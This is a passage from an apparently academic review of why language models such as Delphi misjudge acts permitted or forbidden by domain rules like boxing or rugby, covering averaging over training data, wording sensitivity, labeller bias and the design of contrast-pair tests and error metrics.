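Simulated group chats provide some evidence that models' defaults override local rules. *SCENE* (2026) placed six language models in chats whose members had their own norms and reacted when someone broke them. Across the models, the compliance score was 0.993 when the group favoured informal address but only 0.643 when it favoured formal address. The gap suggests a default towards informality rather than difficulty working out the norm, since a norm of formality should be about as easy to work out as a norm of informality. *SCENE* also attributes some of the failures to default assistant behaviour. Manners in a chat are very different from the rules of boxing, so this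 is evidence about a related ability.

### What a model learns if it ignores the domain

The simplest faulty model takes no account of the domain at all. Training pushes its output towards the share of labellers who called the act wrong, and if the model treats every punch alike, that share is an average over all the domains in which punches occur:

P(wrong | act) = Σ P(d | act) × P(wrong | act, d), summed over every domain d

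Here P(wrong | act, d) is the probability that a labeller calls the act wrong in domain d, and P(d | act) is the share of the act's training examples that come from that domain. Most of the examples come from everyday life, so everyday judgements largely determine the model's verdict.

Suppose, for example, that a training set contains 990 everyday punches, which labellers call wrong 98% of the time, and 10 boxing punches, which they call wrong 10% of the time. The average is (990 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.10) / 1,000, or about 97%. If a model predicts this average for every punch, it is off by less than one percentage point for everyday punches and by 87 points for boxing punches.

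The model's overall score on a test set drawn from the same data as its training set would hardly reveal the problem. If the model calls an act wrong whenever the act is more likely than not to be wrong, it calls every punch wrong and matches 97.1% of the labels. A model that also judged boxing correctly would match 97.9%. Training therefore gives the model little reward for learning about boxing.

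Adding more boxing examples doesn't help if the model still ignores the domain. Boxing would have to supply about 55% of all the punches before the average verdict fell below one half, and the model would then classify punches in the street as acceptable too. It has to learn separate verdicts for boxing and the street, and what distinguishes the two cases.

Real models can use context. Delphi, for example, changed its verdict on ignoring a phone call when the description explained who was calling. The formula therefore applies only to the extent that a model fails to use the context. The averaged verdict is also right for a description that just says "punching someone", since most punches are not in boxing matches. It needs explaining only when a model gives it even though the description names the domain.

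### Charged words

"Stealing" and "punching" mostly occur in descriptions of wrongdoing, so a model can score well by relying mainly on such words. Published examples show that small changes of wording could have large effects on Delphi's judgements. The blog AI Weirdness reported that Delphi called stealing a giraffe from a zoo wrong, but okay "if it's a really awesome giraffe" or if the sign said it was a giraffe. Delphi also called crimes including murder acceptable when "if I really want to" was added. Adding "without apologizing" made it call someone rude for looking at three plush giraffes.

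Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report similar faults in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a revised version of their Delphi paper. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear stayed negative for a cute bear but changed for an ugly one. Delphi labelled genocide "okay" if it creates jobs, and torturing a cat "okay" if others don't see it. It judged practising the drums okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It also made mistakes with idioms, such as classing telling someone to "break a leg" as rude. As in the baseball error, Delphi seems to have taken a word in its ordinary sense when the phrase meant something else.

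These examples come from people who were looking for failures, so they don't show how often Delphi failed. They do show that pleasant phrases could sway it as well as bad words. Adding "creates jobs" could remove its condemnation of an act that nothing should excuse. A model like this might excuse a punch in boxing because the description includes the word "match", and excuse a bite, which the rules forbid, for the same reason.

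Newer models are still sensitive to irrelevant wording. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, inserted 60 emotionally charged but morally irrelevant images and stories into existing moral tests. These could shift the models' judgements by more than 30%, even in clear-cut scenarios. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) used 550 sentences in 27 versions each, changing only gender and pronoun, and found that fairness judgements changed significantly across six model families. Neither study tested domain rules, but a model whose verdict depends on a pronoun may well also give too much weight to the verb used to describe an act.

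Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked inside 14 open models to find out whether the parts that produce a moral verdict respond to moral content, to normative judgement of any kind, or to the word "morally" in the question. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

They used 227 pairs of short phrases, with the phrases in each pair differing by one to three tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, in a moral pair someone comforts or mocks a crying child, and in an etiquette pair a guest greets or avoids the host. Other pairs involved prudence, taste or the quality of someone's evidence, and some described better and worse things without judging conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories checked that each pair was in the right one.

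The team tested attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase while copying in one head's output from its run on the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved. They had already used a separate set of moral pairs to pick out ten heads in each model that seemed to be the moral ones. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the shift in moral judgements as in judgements of prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

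The cue word did explain a different finding. Researchers often describe a model's internal state with "features", patterns that a second, smaller network extracts from it. The features that Liga and colleagues had first identified as moral responded mostly to the word "morally" itself. When the team added "is morally" to a phrase about a harvest after steady rain, these features responded nearly as strongly as they did to moral phrases. Without the cue, they hardly responded even to a moral phrase.

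This makes it unlikely that the tested models judge conduct only when a moral word prompts them to. They may still rely on charged words, because "comforting" and "mocking" already imply a judgement, and the heads attended more than average to the words that differed within each pair. None of the pairs included a conflict between a local rule and an everyday one.

Another result fits the override problem rather well. When the team asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned (morality, prudence, manners and so on), every model picked the annotators' answer for 81 to 92% of the prompts. Yet in the eight smaller models where the team interfered with this information, moral verdicts weakened by only 2 to 11% in seven, and the interference did not specifically weaken them in the eighth. A model can therefore contain information about which standard applies but make little use of it in its verdict.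 The same may hold for "this is a boxing match", but that is a guess, which the same method could test.

### What short descriptions leave out

A phrase such as "punching someone" omits most of what a witness would know. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) measured how much added context changes people's judgements. They asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no moral questions, of which 23 concerned a bare act such as "kill" or "love" and 82 added context, as in "kill time" or "love my parents". They calculated the share of students who said yes to each question and found a highly significant difference between the bare acts and their fuller versions.

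That result was nearly guaranteed, however. The team chose contexts that would make some acts look better or worse and measured each change as an absolute value, so a change in either direction counted in favour of the hypothesis. Their test statistic, 2,278, is the maximum possible for 67 non-zero differences. The study confirms that context matters to people, but it gives little idea of how much it matters in ordinary cases.

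The examples also mix two sorts of context. In "kill time", the context changes the verb's meaning, so the phrase doesn't describe a kind of killing, just as stealing a base isn't a kind of theft. Having a gun "to defend myself", another of the phrases, still involves having a gun, just as a boxer's punch is still a punch. Schramowski and colleagues scored such phrases with BERT, a Google language model, by finding the direction in its internal representations that best separated acts like "help" from acts like "steal". BERT's score for having a gun remained negative in different contexts. The students' view also remained negative, so a default judgement that survives added context is not always an error.

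In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object that Delphi's data contains ethical judgements "in a vacuum", often with no named person or event. One of their examples is "stealing a ball while playing baseball". Basketball players steal balls and baseball players steal bases, so the phrase might be a mistake or describe someone stealing the equipment, and no label for it would mean much. Talat and colleagues add that people sometimes decide moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper, so even a more detailed description may not produce the judgement that a participant would make.

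They also point out that "should" is ambiguous. The answer to "should I do my homework?" can depend on what the speaker wants, on her goals or on the rules. The same is true of "should I foul him?", where a coach, a referee and a moral philosopher might give different answers without disagreeing.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports the idea that bare descriptions make poor training material. They trained a smaller version of Delphi on only the simplest situations, those without words such as "if", "while" or "during" that usually introduce context, which made up about 7% of the Norm Bank. They trained another version on a random 1% of the Norm Bank, which mixed simple and detailed situations. The second version did better despite having about a seventh as many examples. This suggests that a model needs examples in which the verdict changes with the circumstances to learn that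 circumstances matter.

By the same figures, though, about 93% of the Norm Bank's situations contain words of this kind, so Delphi had plenty of context to learn from, but very little of it was about play inside a game. The baseball description named the sport, so missing context can't explain Delphi's error on that question, although a lack of similar training examples might.

### Who labelled the data

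A labeller who has never watched cricket may call a legal play unfair, and the model will learn her mistake. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi's labellers were mostly white Americans. Delphi gave the default verdict on eating with the left hand in India, much as a labeller who didn't know the custom against it would.

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested whether Delphi had absorbed its labellers' wider moral outlook. They adapted standard psychological questionnaires into statements that Delphi could accept or reject. Delphi gave most weight to personal autonomy, followed by religious purity and then community. On a second questionnaire, it ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. Both patterns roughly match what psychologists have found among younger, more liberal Americans, the group that crowdwork platforms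 over-represent.

A third questionnaire measured utilitarian attitudes. Delphi accepted every statement about treating everyone's welfare equally, but none saying that harm can be justified for a greater good. The usual argument for letting a defence lawyer discredit a truthful witness depends on such a trade-off, so a model that rejects these trade-offs in general will probably reject this one.

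Delphi's handling of adverbs complicates these scores. It agreed with nearly all the statements on one questionnaire and rejected nearly all their direct negations, so Fraser and colleagues had to compare milder versions containing words such as "sometimes" and "rarely". Delphi almost always accepted "Sometimes I am proud of my country", apparently treating "sometimes" as part of "always", whereas most people would take it to mean "sometimes, but not always". A low score for loyalty may therefore partly reflect how Delphi interprets these words.

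None of this measures whether labellers know the rules of a sport. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for baseball, because American crowdworkers would probably know that stealing a base is legal. It is more plausible for cricket or the duties of a defence lawyer, and there majority voting would add to the errors. Jiang and colleagues had three people rate each of Delphi's phrases and used the majority verdict. If, to use invented numbers again, 40% of raters know an obscure rule and the rest apply the everyday verdict, a majority of three will be right only about 35% of the time. Such a vote can mark a correct answer as a mistake, so the fault would affect the test as well as the training.

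### The dispute over averaging

Talat and colleagues' main objection is that a model trained on such labels, whoever supplies them, can at best reproduce what a poll of the same people would have found. They argue that average opinion is no substitute for ethics, which people work out through debate and dissent. They consider any model of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy", partly because nobody can hold it responsible for its verdicts. They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes people's views, since outputting "It's wrong" tells someone how to act. Finally, they object that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with health advice and religious rules. For instance, Delphi's "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is health advice, not a moral verdict.

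Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, replied to an earlier version of this critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports the moral views of thousands of people without endorsing them, and warn users that Delphi's outputs are for research only. They answer the charge that conflicting judgements can't yield a consistent ethics by arguing that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

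The comparison with a survey is only partly fair, because a survey report would identify the people asked, and Delphi's "It's wrong" comes with no such information. This omission is serious in sport, where the general public's views don't decide whether a tackle is legal, and players or referees might answer differently from Reddit users.

A moral inquiry can begin from conflicting judgements, but two labellers who disagree about a punch may not be in conflict if one is thinking of a street and the other of a boxing ring. Both are correct, and averaging their answers discards the difference in setting that explains their disagreement. Philosophers look for such facts when intuitions conflict, but ordinary training has no step for finding them, so the model can learn from them only if the description includes them.

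The Delphi team deliberately includes manners among its norms. Liga and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap between kinds of norms isn't peculiar to Delphi, since general-purpose models whose main training data wasn't the Norm Bank also use the same attention heads for rudeness, imprudence and wrongdoing. Labels that separate these norms more clearly might help a model report which standard an act breaches, but its verdict might still not depend on that standard.

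### A bias towards strictness

Models may condemn boxers because they condemn too much in general. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for this explanation in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. Their dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday breaches of social norms taken from Social Chemistry 101. They asked 871 people how the person at fault and various observers would feel, and what the observers would do and ought to do. They put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

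People expected restraint, especially from strangers. "Do nothing" made up 22% of the responses they predicted from family and close friends, 38% of those from acquaintances and 60% of those from strangers. The models predicted more punishment than people did, mainly gossip and verbal confrontation. The three open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

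Rai and colleagues suggest three possible causes: training text that contains more outrage than tolerance, later training that rewards decisive answers, and safety policies that encourage open condemnation. They did not test any of these. They also warn that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, so the human answers may be too severe and the models' answers even further off than they appear.

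Judging an act is different from predicting its punishment, and the six models disagreed about how wrong the acts were. The three open models rated the acts as more wrong than people did, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came close to the human ratings, and Claude rated the acts as less wrong. A model can therefore rate an act as less wrong than people do and still predict that onlookers will object to it.

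Other studies have found that models are lenient. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared 13 models with human verdicts on a second dataset, CMoral, and on posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Twelve of the models were more lenient than people on the Reddit posts, and all 13 were more lenient on CMoral, by 2 to 39 percentage points. Reddit users who choose to judge strangers may be a harsh standard of comparison, but much of this field relies on such sources.

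Models can also judge motives more favourably than people do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and models judged characters who either disclosed something or stayed silent. The models largely agreed with people about which choices reflected well on a character, but they rated helpful motives 1.13 scale points higher and competitive motives 1.07 points lower. It isn't obvious whether this would make their verdicts harsher or more lenient in sport, where competitive motives are normal and mostly harmless.

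General strictness looks like a weak explanation for these mistakes. Some models may be too strict, and that might explain why they condemn some punches, but it can't explain why a model would approve of a midfielder picking up the ball. We would expect both mistakes from a model that averages over everyday examples.

### Which errors should shrink in larger models

Lack of knowledge about a domain should matter less in large general-purpose models than it did in Delphi. Their training text includes rulebooks, match reports and arguments among fans, so they don't depend on a few thousand crowdworkers to learn that stealing a base is legal. The crudest errors caused by wording should also become rarer, since many baseball reports in that text use "stole second" without implying blame. The results on distractors and pronouns suggest that subtler effects of wording will remain.

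Making Delphi larger improved its accuracy only slightly. On the two-class task, a version built on T5-11B scored 93.3% and one built on the smaller T5-large scored 91.5%. Both learned from the same labels, so a larger network could only learn those labels more thoroughly, including any mistakes the labellers made about a sport. The same applies to any model that developers fine-tune on everyday judgements or select for agreement with them.

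More capable models may also get better at letting a local rule override a default. In *SCENE*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted measurably to the evidence of a group's norm, while the other four models did not. These two also differ from the rest in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Reasoning before answering probably helps too. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Jin and colleagues found in 2022 that working through a case step by step helped models predict more accurately when people think a rule may be broken.

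Making a model larger cannot supply a fact that a description leaves out. A larger model could output a question about whether the punch happened in a boxing match, or a separate answer for each possibility, but not if the test accepts only "wrong" or "not wrong". There is also no good reason to expect larger models to be less strict. Strictness may depend on the feedback that developers give after the initial training, and Rai and colleagues leave open whether the bias they found begins then or earlier.

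Greater sensitivity to context can also lead a model to excuse acts that the context does not justify. A model that permits a punch because it happens "in a boxing match" may permit a bite for the same reason. In an extreme case, Delphi approved of genocide "if it creates jobs".

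## How the failure is tested and measured

To test whether a model applies the rules of boxing, researchers have to include acts that the rules forbid, such as biting, as well as legal punches. If the test contained only legal punches, a model that labels everything in a boxing match acceptable would also pass. Before choosing the acts, researchers have to decide whose verdict counts as correct.

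### Whose verdict counts as correct

The correct answers for a test about a sport could come from the rulebook, the officials, the players or the general public. By all four standards, a legal punch in a boxing match is probably acceptable and a bite is wrong. The standards may differ on a tactical foul, such as pulling an attacker's shirt to stop a counter-attack. A formalist would take the answers from the rulebook, and a conventionalist from the players and officials who share the sport's ethos. A broad internalist would not treat any of the four as final, since each can be wrong about the sport's purpose.

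Each source also has practical faults. A rulebook identifies offences but rarely specifies how blameworthy they are. Referees' decisions reflect experience of applying the rules, but they include mistakes. The referee allowed Maradona's handball goal in 1986, so a dataset built from match decisions would record it as legal. Players know their sport's conventions but have an interest in excusing their own conduct.

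The choice also limits what a score can mean. Suppose players' judgments differ from the rulebook on 20 of 100 acts. A model that predicts those judgments perfectly will score 80% against the rulebook, and raising that score would make the model worse at predicting them.

Athletes may also reason differently about sport than about the rest of their lives. In the 1980s, the American psychologists Brenda Bredemeier and David Shields compared how people reasoned about moral dilemmas in the two settings. They found that reasoning about sport tended to be more self-centred and called it "game reasoning". Their work is the main psychological support for the idea of bracketed morality. However, they scored how mature people's reasons were, not whether their verdicts were correct. A boxer who thinks only about winning may still correctly conclude that he is allowed to punch his opponent.

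Later work asked athletes about particular acts. Chen and Wang (2019), in *Development of Experimental Materials on Moral Judgment in Sport*, first gathered examples of misconduct from 598 Chinese news reports and interviews with 90 elite athletes. They sorted these into violence, doping, match-fixing or deliberate losing, and dishonesty that only the athlete knew about. Examples of the last kind came mainly from the interviews, so a dataset compiled only from news reports would have missed most of them.

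Chen and Wang then wrote 160 short dilemmas, 40 for each category, and gave them to 187 athletes from Shanghai, whose sports included boxing, football and fencing. The athletes said whether they would do what the dilemma described and separately rated how morally acceptable it was on a five-point scale. Their answers to both questions varied strongly by category. The F statistic, which would be near 1 if the category made no difference, was 236.60 for whether they would do it and 58.22 for whether it was acceptable. Asking the two questions separately makes sense because a defender may admit that he would pull a shirt and still think it wrong.

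These dilemmas alone would not be enough to test a model on domain rules. All of them describe misconduct, so they can't be used to check whether a model condemns legal play. The categories are also too broad to isolate tactical fouls. Pulling an opponent is grouped with strangling as physical violence, and time-wasting is grouped with match-fixing. Chen and Wang did not put the dilemmas to referees or spectators, so their figures can't be used to tell how far athletes differ from other groups. Measuring that difference would require each group to label the same acts. A test designer who collected those labels could publish a score against each set.

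### Writing the test items

A contrast pair is two descriptions that differ in one respect, here the domain, so that any change in the verdict can be traced to that difference. Changing only the domain is difficult. For example, "A man punched a stranger" and "a boxer punched his opponent" differ in the setting, but also in who the people are and how they know each other. One solution is to keep the main sentence and the name of the sport in both descriptions and change only the opening.

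| Kind of case | Opening outside the domain | Opening inside the domain | Sentence common to both | Correct verdicts (outside, inside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outside but allowed inside | Walking home after a rugby match, | During a rugby match, | Tom tackled Sam, an opponent who was carrying the ball, round the waist. | Wrong, acceptable |
| Harmless outside but forbidden inside | Tidying up after a football match, | During a football match, | Ana, a midfielder, picked up the ball. | Acceptable, wrong |
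| Against the rules but accepted by many players | In a queue after a football match, | During a football match, | Leo held Max, an opponent, back by the shirt to stop him getting past. | Wrong, depends on the standard |
| Wrong both inside and outside | In the car park after a boxing match, | During a boxing match, | Ben bit Carl, his opponent, on the ear. | Wrong, wrong |

A model can't get these pairs right just by noticing the word "rugby" or "boxing", because the word appears in both descriptions. Other features also need to stay the same within each pair. Chen and Wang controlled variables such as the length, style and point of view of their dilemmas, drawing on a list of 19 that Christensen and Gomila compiled from earlier experiments. The descriptions should also omit words such as "clean" and "cynical", because they give away the verdict.

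The shirt-pull has no single correct label inside the match. A designer can give it one label for the rulebook and another for the players, but should leave it out of any overall score unless the standard is stated. Adding pairs in which both acts take place during a match, such as a punch above the belt and a punch below it, would also help test whether the model can apply the rule or has only learned that boxing permits violence.

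For every pair, the designer should also ask the model directly about the rule, such as "May a rugby player tackle an opponent who is carrying the ball?" The designer should ask this in a separate conversation, because asking it first could remind the model of a rule it would otherwise have failed to apply.

Suppose a model judges both descriptions correctly in 60 of 100 pairs and answers 80 of the rule questions correctly, including those for all 60 successful pairs. Of its 40 failures, 20 could be due to not having learned the rule, but the other 20 happened even though it answered the rule question correctly. When it answers that question correctly, it gets 75% of the pairs right. The designer could then repeat those 20 failed pairs with the rule written into the description. If the errors disappear, the model had learned the rule but didn't retrieve it when judging the act. If they remain,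 the rule is probably not overriding the model's everyday verdict.

### Counting the errors

With the labels fixed, three measures describe most of what can go wrong:

Wrongful condemnation rate = allowed acts that the model calls wrong ÷ all allowed acts

Wrongful permission rate = forbidden acts that the model calls acceptable ÷ all forbidden acts

Paired accuracy = pairs in which the model judges both acts correctly ÷ all pairs

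"Allowed" and "forbidden" here mean allowed or forbidden by everyday morality when the description is set outside the domain, and by the chosen domain standard when it is set inside. Researchers should report refusals and replies of "it depends" separately, since counting them as right or wrong verdicts would distort the rates.

A hypothetical test has 100 pairs of items, and in each pair the same act is wrong outside the domain but allowed inside it. A model that condemns every act gets all 100 outside items right and all 100 inside items wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its paired accuracy is zero because it never gets both items in a pair right. A model that guesses at random would have about the same ordinary accuracy, but its paired accuracy would be about 25%.

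Paired accuracy can also mislead if all the pairs are of the same kind. The next table gives the paired accuracy of five crude strategies on three kinds of pair, excluding the disputed tactical fouls.

| Strategy | Wrong outside, allowed inside | Harmless outside, forbidden inside | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn every act | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always give the everyday verdict | 0% | 0% | 100% |
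| Give the everyday verdict outside, accept everything inside | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Give the everyday verdict outside, reverse it inside | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A model that always reverses its verdict during a match gets every pair right in the first two columns, but it would also classify Ben biting Carl's ear during a match as acceptable. Only the pairs with acts that are wrong in both settings test for this error.

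The first two strategies have identical paired accuracies, but their error rates differ. With 100 pairs of each kind, there are 200 allowed acts and 400 forbidden ones. A model that condemns everything wrongly condemns all of the allowed acts and wrongly permits none of the forbidden ones. A model that always gives the everyday verdict wrongly condemns 50% of the allowed acts (the rugby tackles) and wrongly permits 25% of the forbidden ones (the handballs). The error rates can therefore help distinguish a model that is too strict in general from one that ignores the domain.

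A test with few domain cases can hide these failures, and can even give a higher score to the model that fails more of those cases. Suppose a test has 2,000 items, of which 1,960 are everyday acts and 40 are acts allowed only inside a sport. Model A judges 95% of the everyday acts correctly and none of the sporting ones, so it scores 93.1% overall. Model B judges 92.5% of the everyday acts and all the sporting ones correctly, but scores only 92.7%.

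Reporting the 40 cases separately would expose the failure, but 40 are too few to measure a less extreme failure. If a model gets half of 40 pairs right, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points. With 400 pairs, it is about 5 points.

### Small edits that reverse a verdict

*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) applied this approach to everyday stories. It tested a version of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than Delphi, trained on Moral Stories, one of the datasets that went into Delphi. The classifier correctly labelled 99.55% of the 2,000 original test items. When Fitzgerald changed a few words in 188 stories so that the correct label reversed, accuracy on those stories fell to 51.58%.

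This score means that the classifier responded to about half of the edits, not that it guessed at random. Every edit reversed the correct label, so a classifier that kept all its old verdicts would have scored close to zero. If the classifier judged the original versions of these stories as accurately as it judged the main test set, its paired accuracy was about 51%.

A few of the edits changed a person's role, which comes close to changing the domain. In one original, Sam is judging an acting competition and congratulates the winners with a big smile. In the edited version, he is the judge in a murder trial and congratulates the witnesses, and the same smile conflicts with his duty to appear impartial. The classifier correctly judged 53% of the stories in which the occupation changed, but there were only 15, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. It did better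 when the setting changed (71% of 35 stories) and worst when an object changed (26% of 23), as when a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones.

Some of the new labels are open to dispute. In one story, which the dataset labels immoral, George calls an ambulance for a small cut from a nail. Fitzgerald made the nail rusty and changed the label to moral, but a cut that may need a tetanus jab hardly justifies an ambulance. With only 23 stories in that group, each doubtful label moves the score by more than four points. A test of domain rules would need people who know the domain to check the labels independently.

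Fitzgerald also made edits that should not have changed the verdict. Changing the characters' names or genders caused no errors in 324 stories, so editing alone did not confuse the classifier, but adding a misleading judgement did. Accuracy was 77% when the text stated the wrong verdict outright, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", and 59% when it only hinted at the wrong verdict. The hints may have caused more errors because they also changed the facts slightly. For example, describing a man as reaching "threateningly" towards a cat suggests a different gesture.

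### How far context moves a model

Fitzgerald's classifier gave only a label, so a small shift towards the correct answer would have gone unnoticed. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured such shifts in 22 general-purpose models. They were responding to a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*, in which Haas and colleagues urge researchers to study how moral decisions respond to many moral and non-moral factors at once.

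Sauter and Schirmer started with dilemmas in which a person can either keep or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They then added context of three types. Some versions spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and some replaced strangers with family members. The final set had 302 dilemmas and 585 variations. For each one they calculated a contextual preference shift:

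Shift = P(model breaks the rule | dilemma with added context) − P(model breaks the rule | original dilemma)

To estimate each probability, they asked a model the same question 60 times, using three question formats and two orders for the options, with ten repetitions of each combination. For example, if a model chose to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers about strangers and 18 of 60 about family, the shift would be 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

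Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas moved about as much as the others. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to family ties (a shift of 0.122), then to suffering (0.105) and benefits (0.083), whereas benefits had the largest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to context as they did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but the rank correlation between its shifts and theirs was 0.61 for suffering and 0.52 for benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 50%, but its correlations were 0.20 and 0.40. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 20 dilemmas, but they are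 a good reason to test the response to context directly instead of inferring it from accuracy on simple cases.

The same formula could measure how much a model's verdict changes when an act moves into a rugby match, but researchers would have to interpret the result differently. Sauter and Schirmer chose ambiguous dilemmas without agreed answers, so they could measure the size of a shift but not whether it was right. For Tom's tackle, the probability that the model calls the act acceptable should rise from near zero to near one, so a shift of ten points in the right direction would still leave the verdict wrong. For Ana's handball, the probability should fall by about as much, so averaging the two kinds of case could produce a shift of nearly zero for a model that judges both perfectly. For Ben's bite, it should not change. The measure can therefore detect partial progress, as long as researchers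 report it separately for each kind of case.

### Wording and instructions

A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the domain. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this on 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 to the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways and asked four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) who was at fault.

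Minor edits, such as changing the weather or deleting a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Telling the same story from a different point of view or without the forum's usual phrasing altered 24.3%, and the third-person version altered the most, at 27.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and agreed that all of them kept the original moral conflict.

Models' verdicts also vary when the dilemma is unchanged. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original dilemmas three times, the three verdicts failed to match in 8.3% of cases on average. They conclude that the effect of minor edits is mostly noise, but this may understate the effect. When two of the three runs agree, only one differs from the usual verdict, so a single rerun would differ in only about 3% of cases. Compared with that rate, the minor edits seem to have had some effect. The effect of point of view is well above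 the noise on either calculation.

The verdicts depended on the instructions as much as on the story. On 100 unedited dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Another 22.5% changed in a separate test that moved the same instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). When the models received only the dilemma and were not asked for a verdict, 55% of verdicts changed. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many answers gave advice without assigning fault. Part of that 55% reflects the difficulty of turning free advice into a verdict, since two human annotators agreed on the category for only 66% of such answers. Four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the different instructions.

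These results show a risk in writing contrast pairs. If the street version begins "I punched him" and the ring version begins "A boxer punched his opponent", the point of view changes along with the domain. Across these four models, a change like that altered about a quarter of the verdicts, and a researcher could easily mistake this for an effect of the rules. Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas changed most, so clear cases such as the rugby tackle may be more stable, but a test should check this. A sensible procedure is to run every pair several times, in more than one wording and under more than one set of instructions, and to report how much the score varies.

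Repeating the test also shows how much random error lowers paired accuracy. A model that judges each act correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs right, even if it understands the domain.

### Assessing reasons

A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, it might answer that Tom's tackle is acceptable because Sam wasn't hurt, but that reason would also excuse a harmless tackle in the street. A better reason would be that both men were playing rugby, Sam had the ball and the rules allow a tackle round the waist.

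In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose making such reasons a main object of testing. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 75% compared the models' answers with a reference standard. Only 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, and only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Almost all the papers gave models cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts.

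They suggest judging a model by whether it is reasonable, meaning that it gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. The reasons it gives should also be the ones that produced the verdict, but none of the 69 papers investigated whether they were. Contrast pairs can partly check this. If a model cites the rules of rugby to excuse Tom but gives the same verdict when the match is over, the rules probably did not determine its answer.

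In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues asked six models to identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a judgement and list any further information that would help. Members of the public then compared pairs of anonymous responses, some from models and some from people without philosophical training, and chose the better one on each point.

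On 12 cases from published work, the models did at least as well as people on every point. The team then tested them on 12 unpublished cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, while the other three did about as well. The largest gap was modest. The team's statistical model implies that raters would prefer Claude's list of features to the human one about 41% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

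Kilov and colleagues plausibly conclude that tidy cases make models look more competent than they are. But the new cases were unpublished as well as untidier, so models may have done better on the published cases partly because they had seen them in training. The raters may also have responded to style. They did not rate professional philosophers above untrained people on any point, which could mean that the philosophers reasoned no better or that the raters couldn't tell. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may be a different size for current ones.

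The team left out legal and institutional questions to avoid confusing moral judgement with other kinds, but a test of domain rules has to include them. It could use the same five steps, with match reports or trial transcripts in place of short descriptions and referees or lawyers as raters.

### Whether there is a right answer to measure

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers, and they contend that researchers who supply them are assuming moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral facts. Philosophers have long disputed that view, so the researchers would have to prove it rather than assume it.

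LaCroix and Luccioni also criticise the use of moral dilemmas as test items. In the best-known example, most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. Philosophers use such cases to bring out conflicts between moral theories and intuitions, and because the cases work by dividing opinion, they are a poor source of correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather ask which values a system follows and whose they are.

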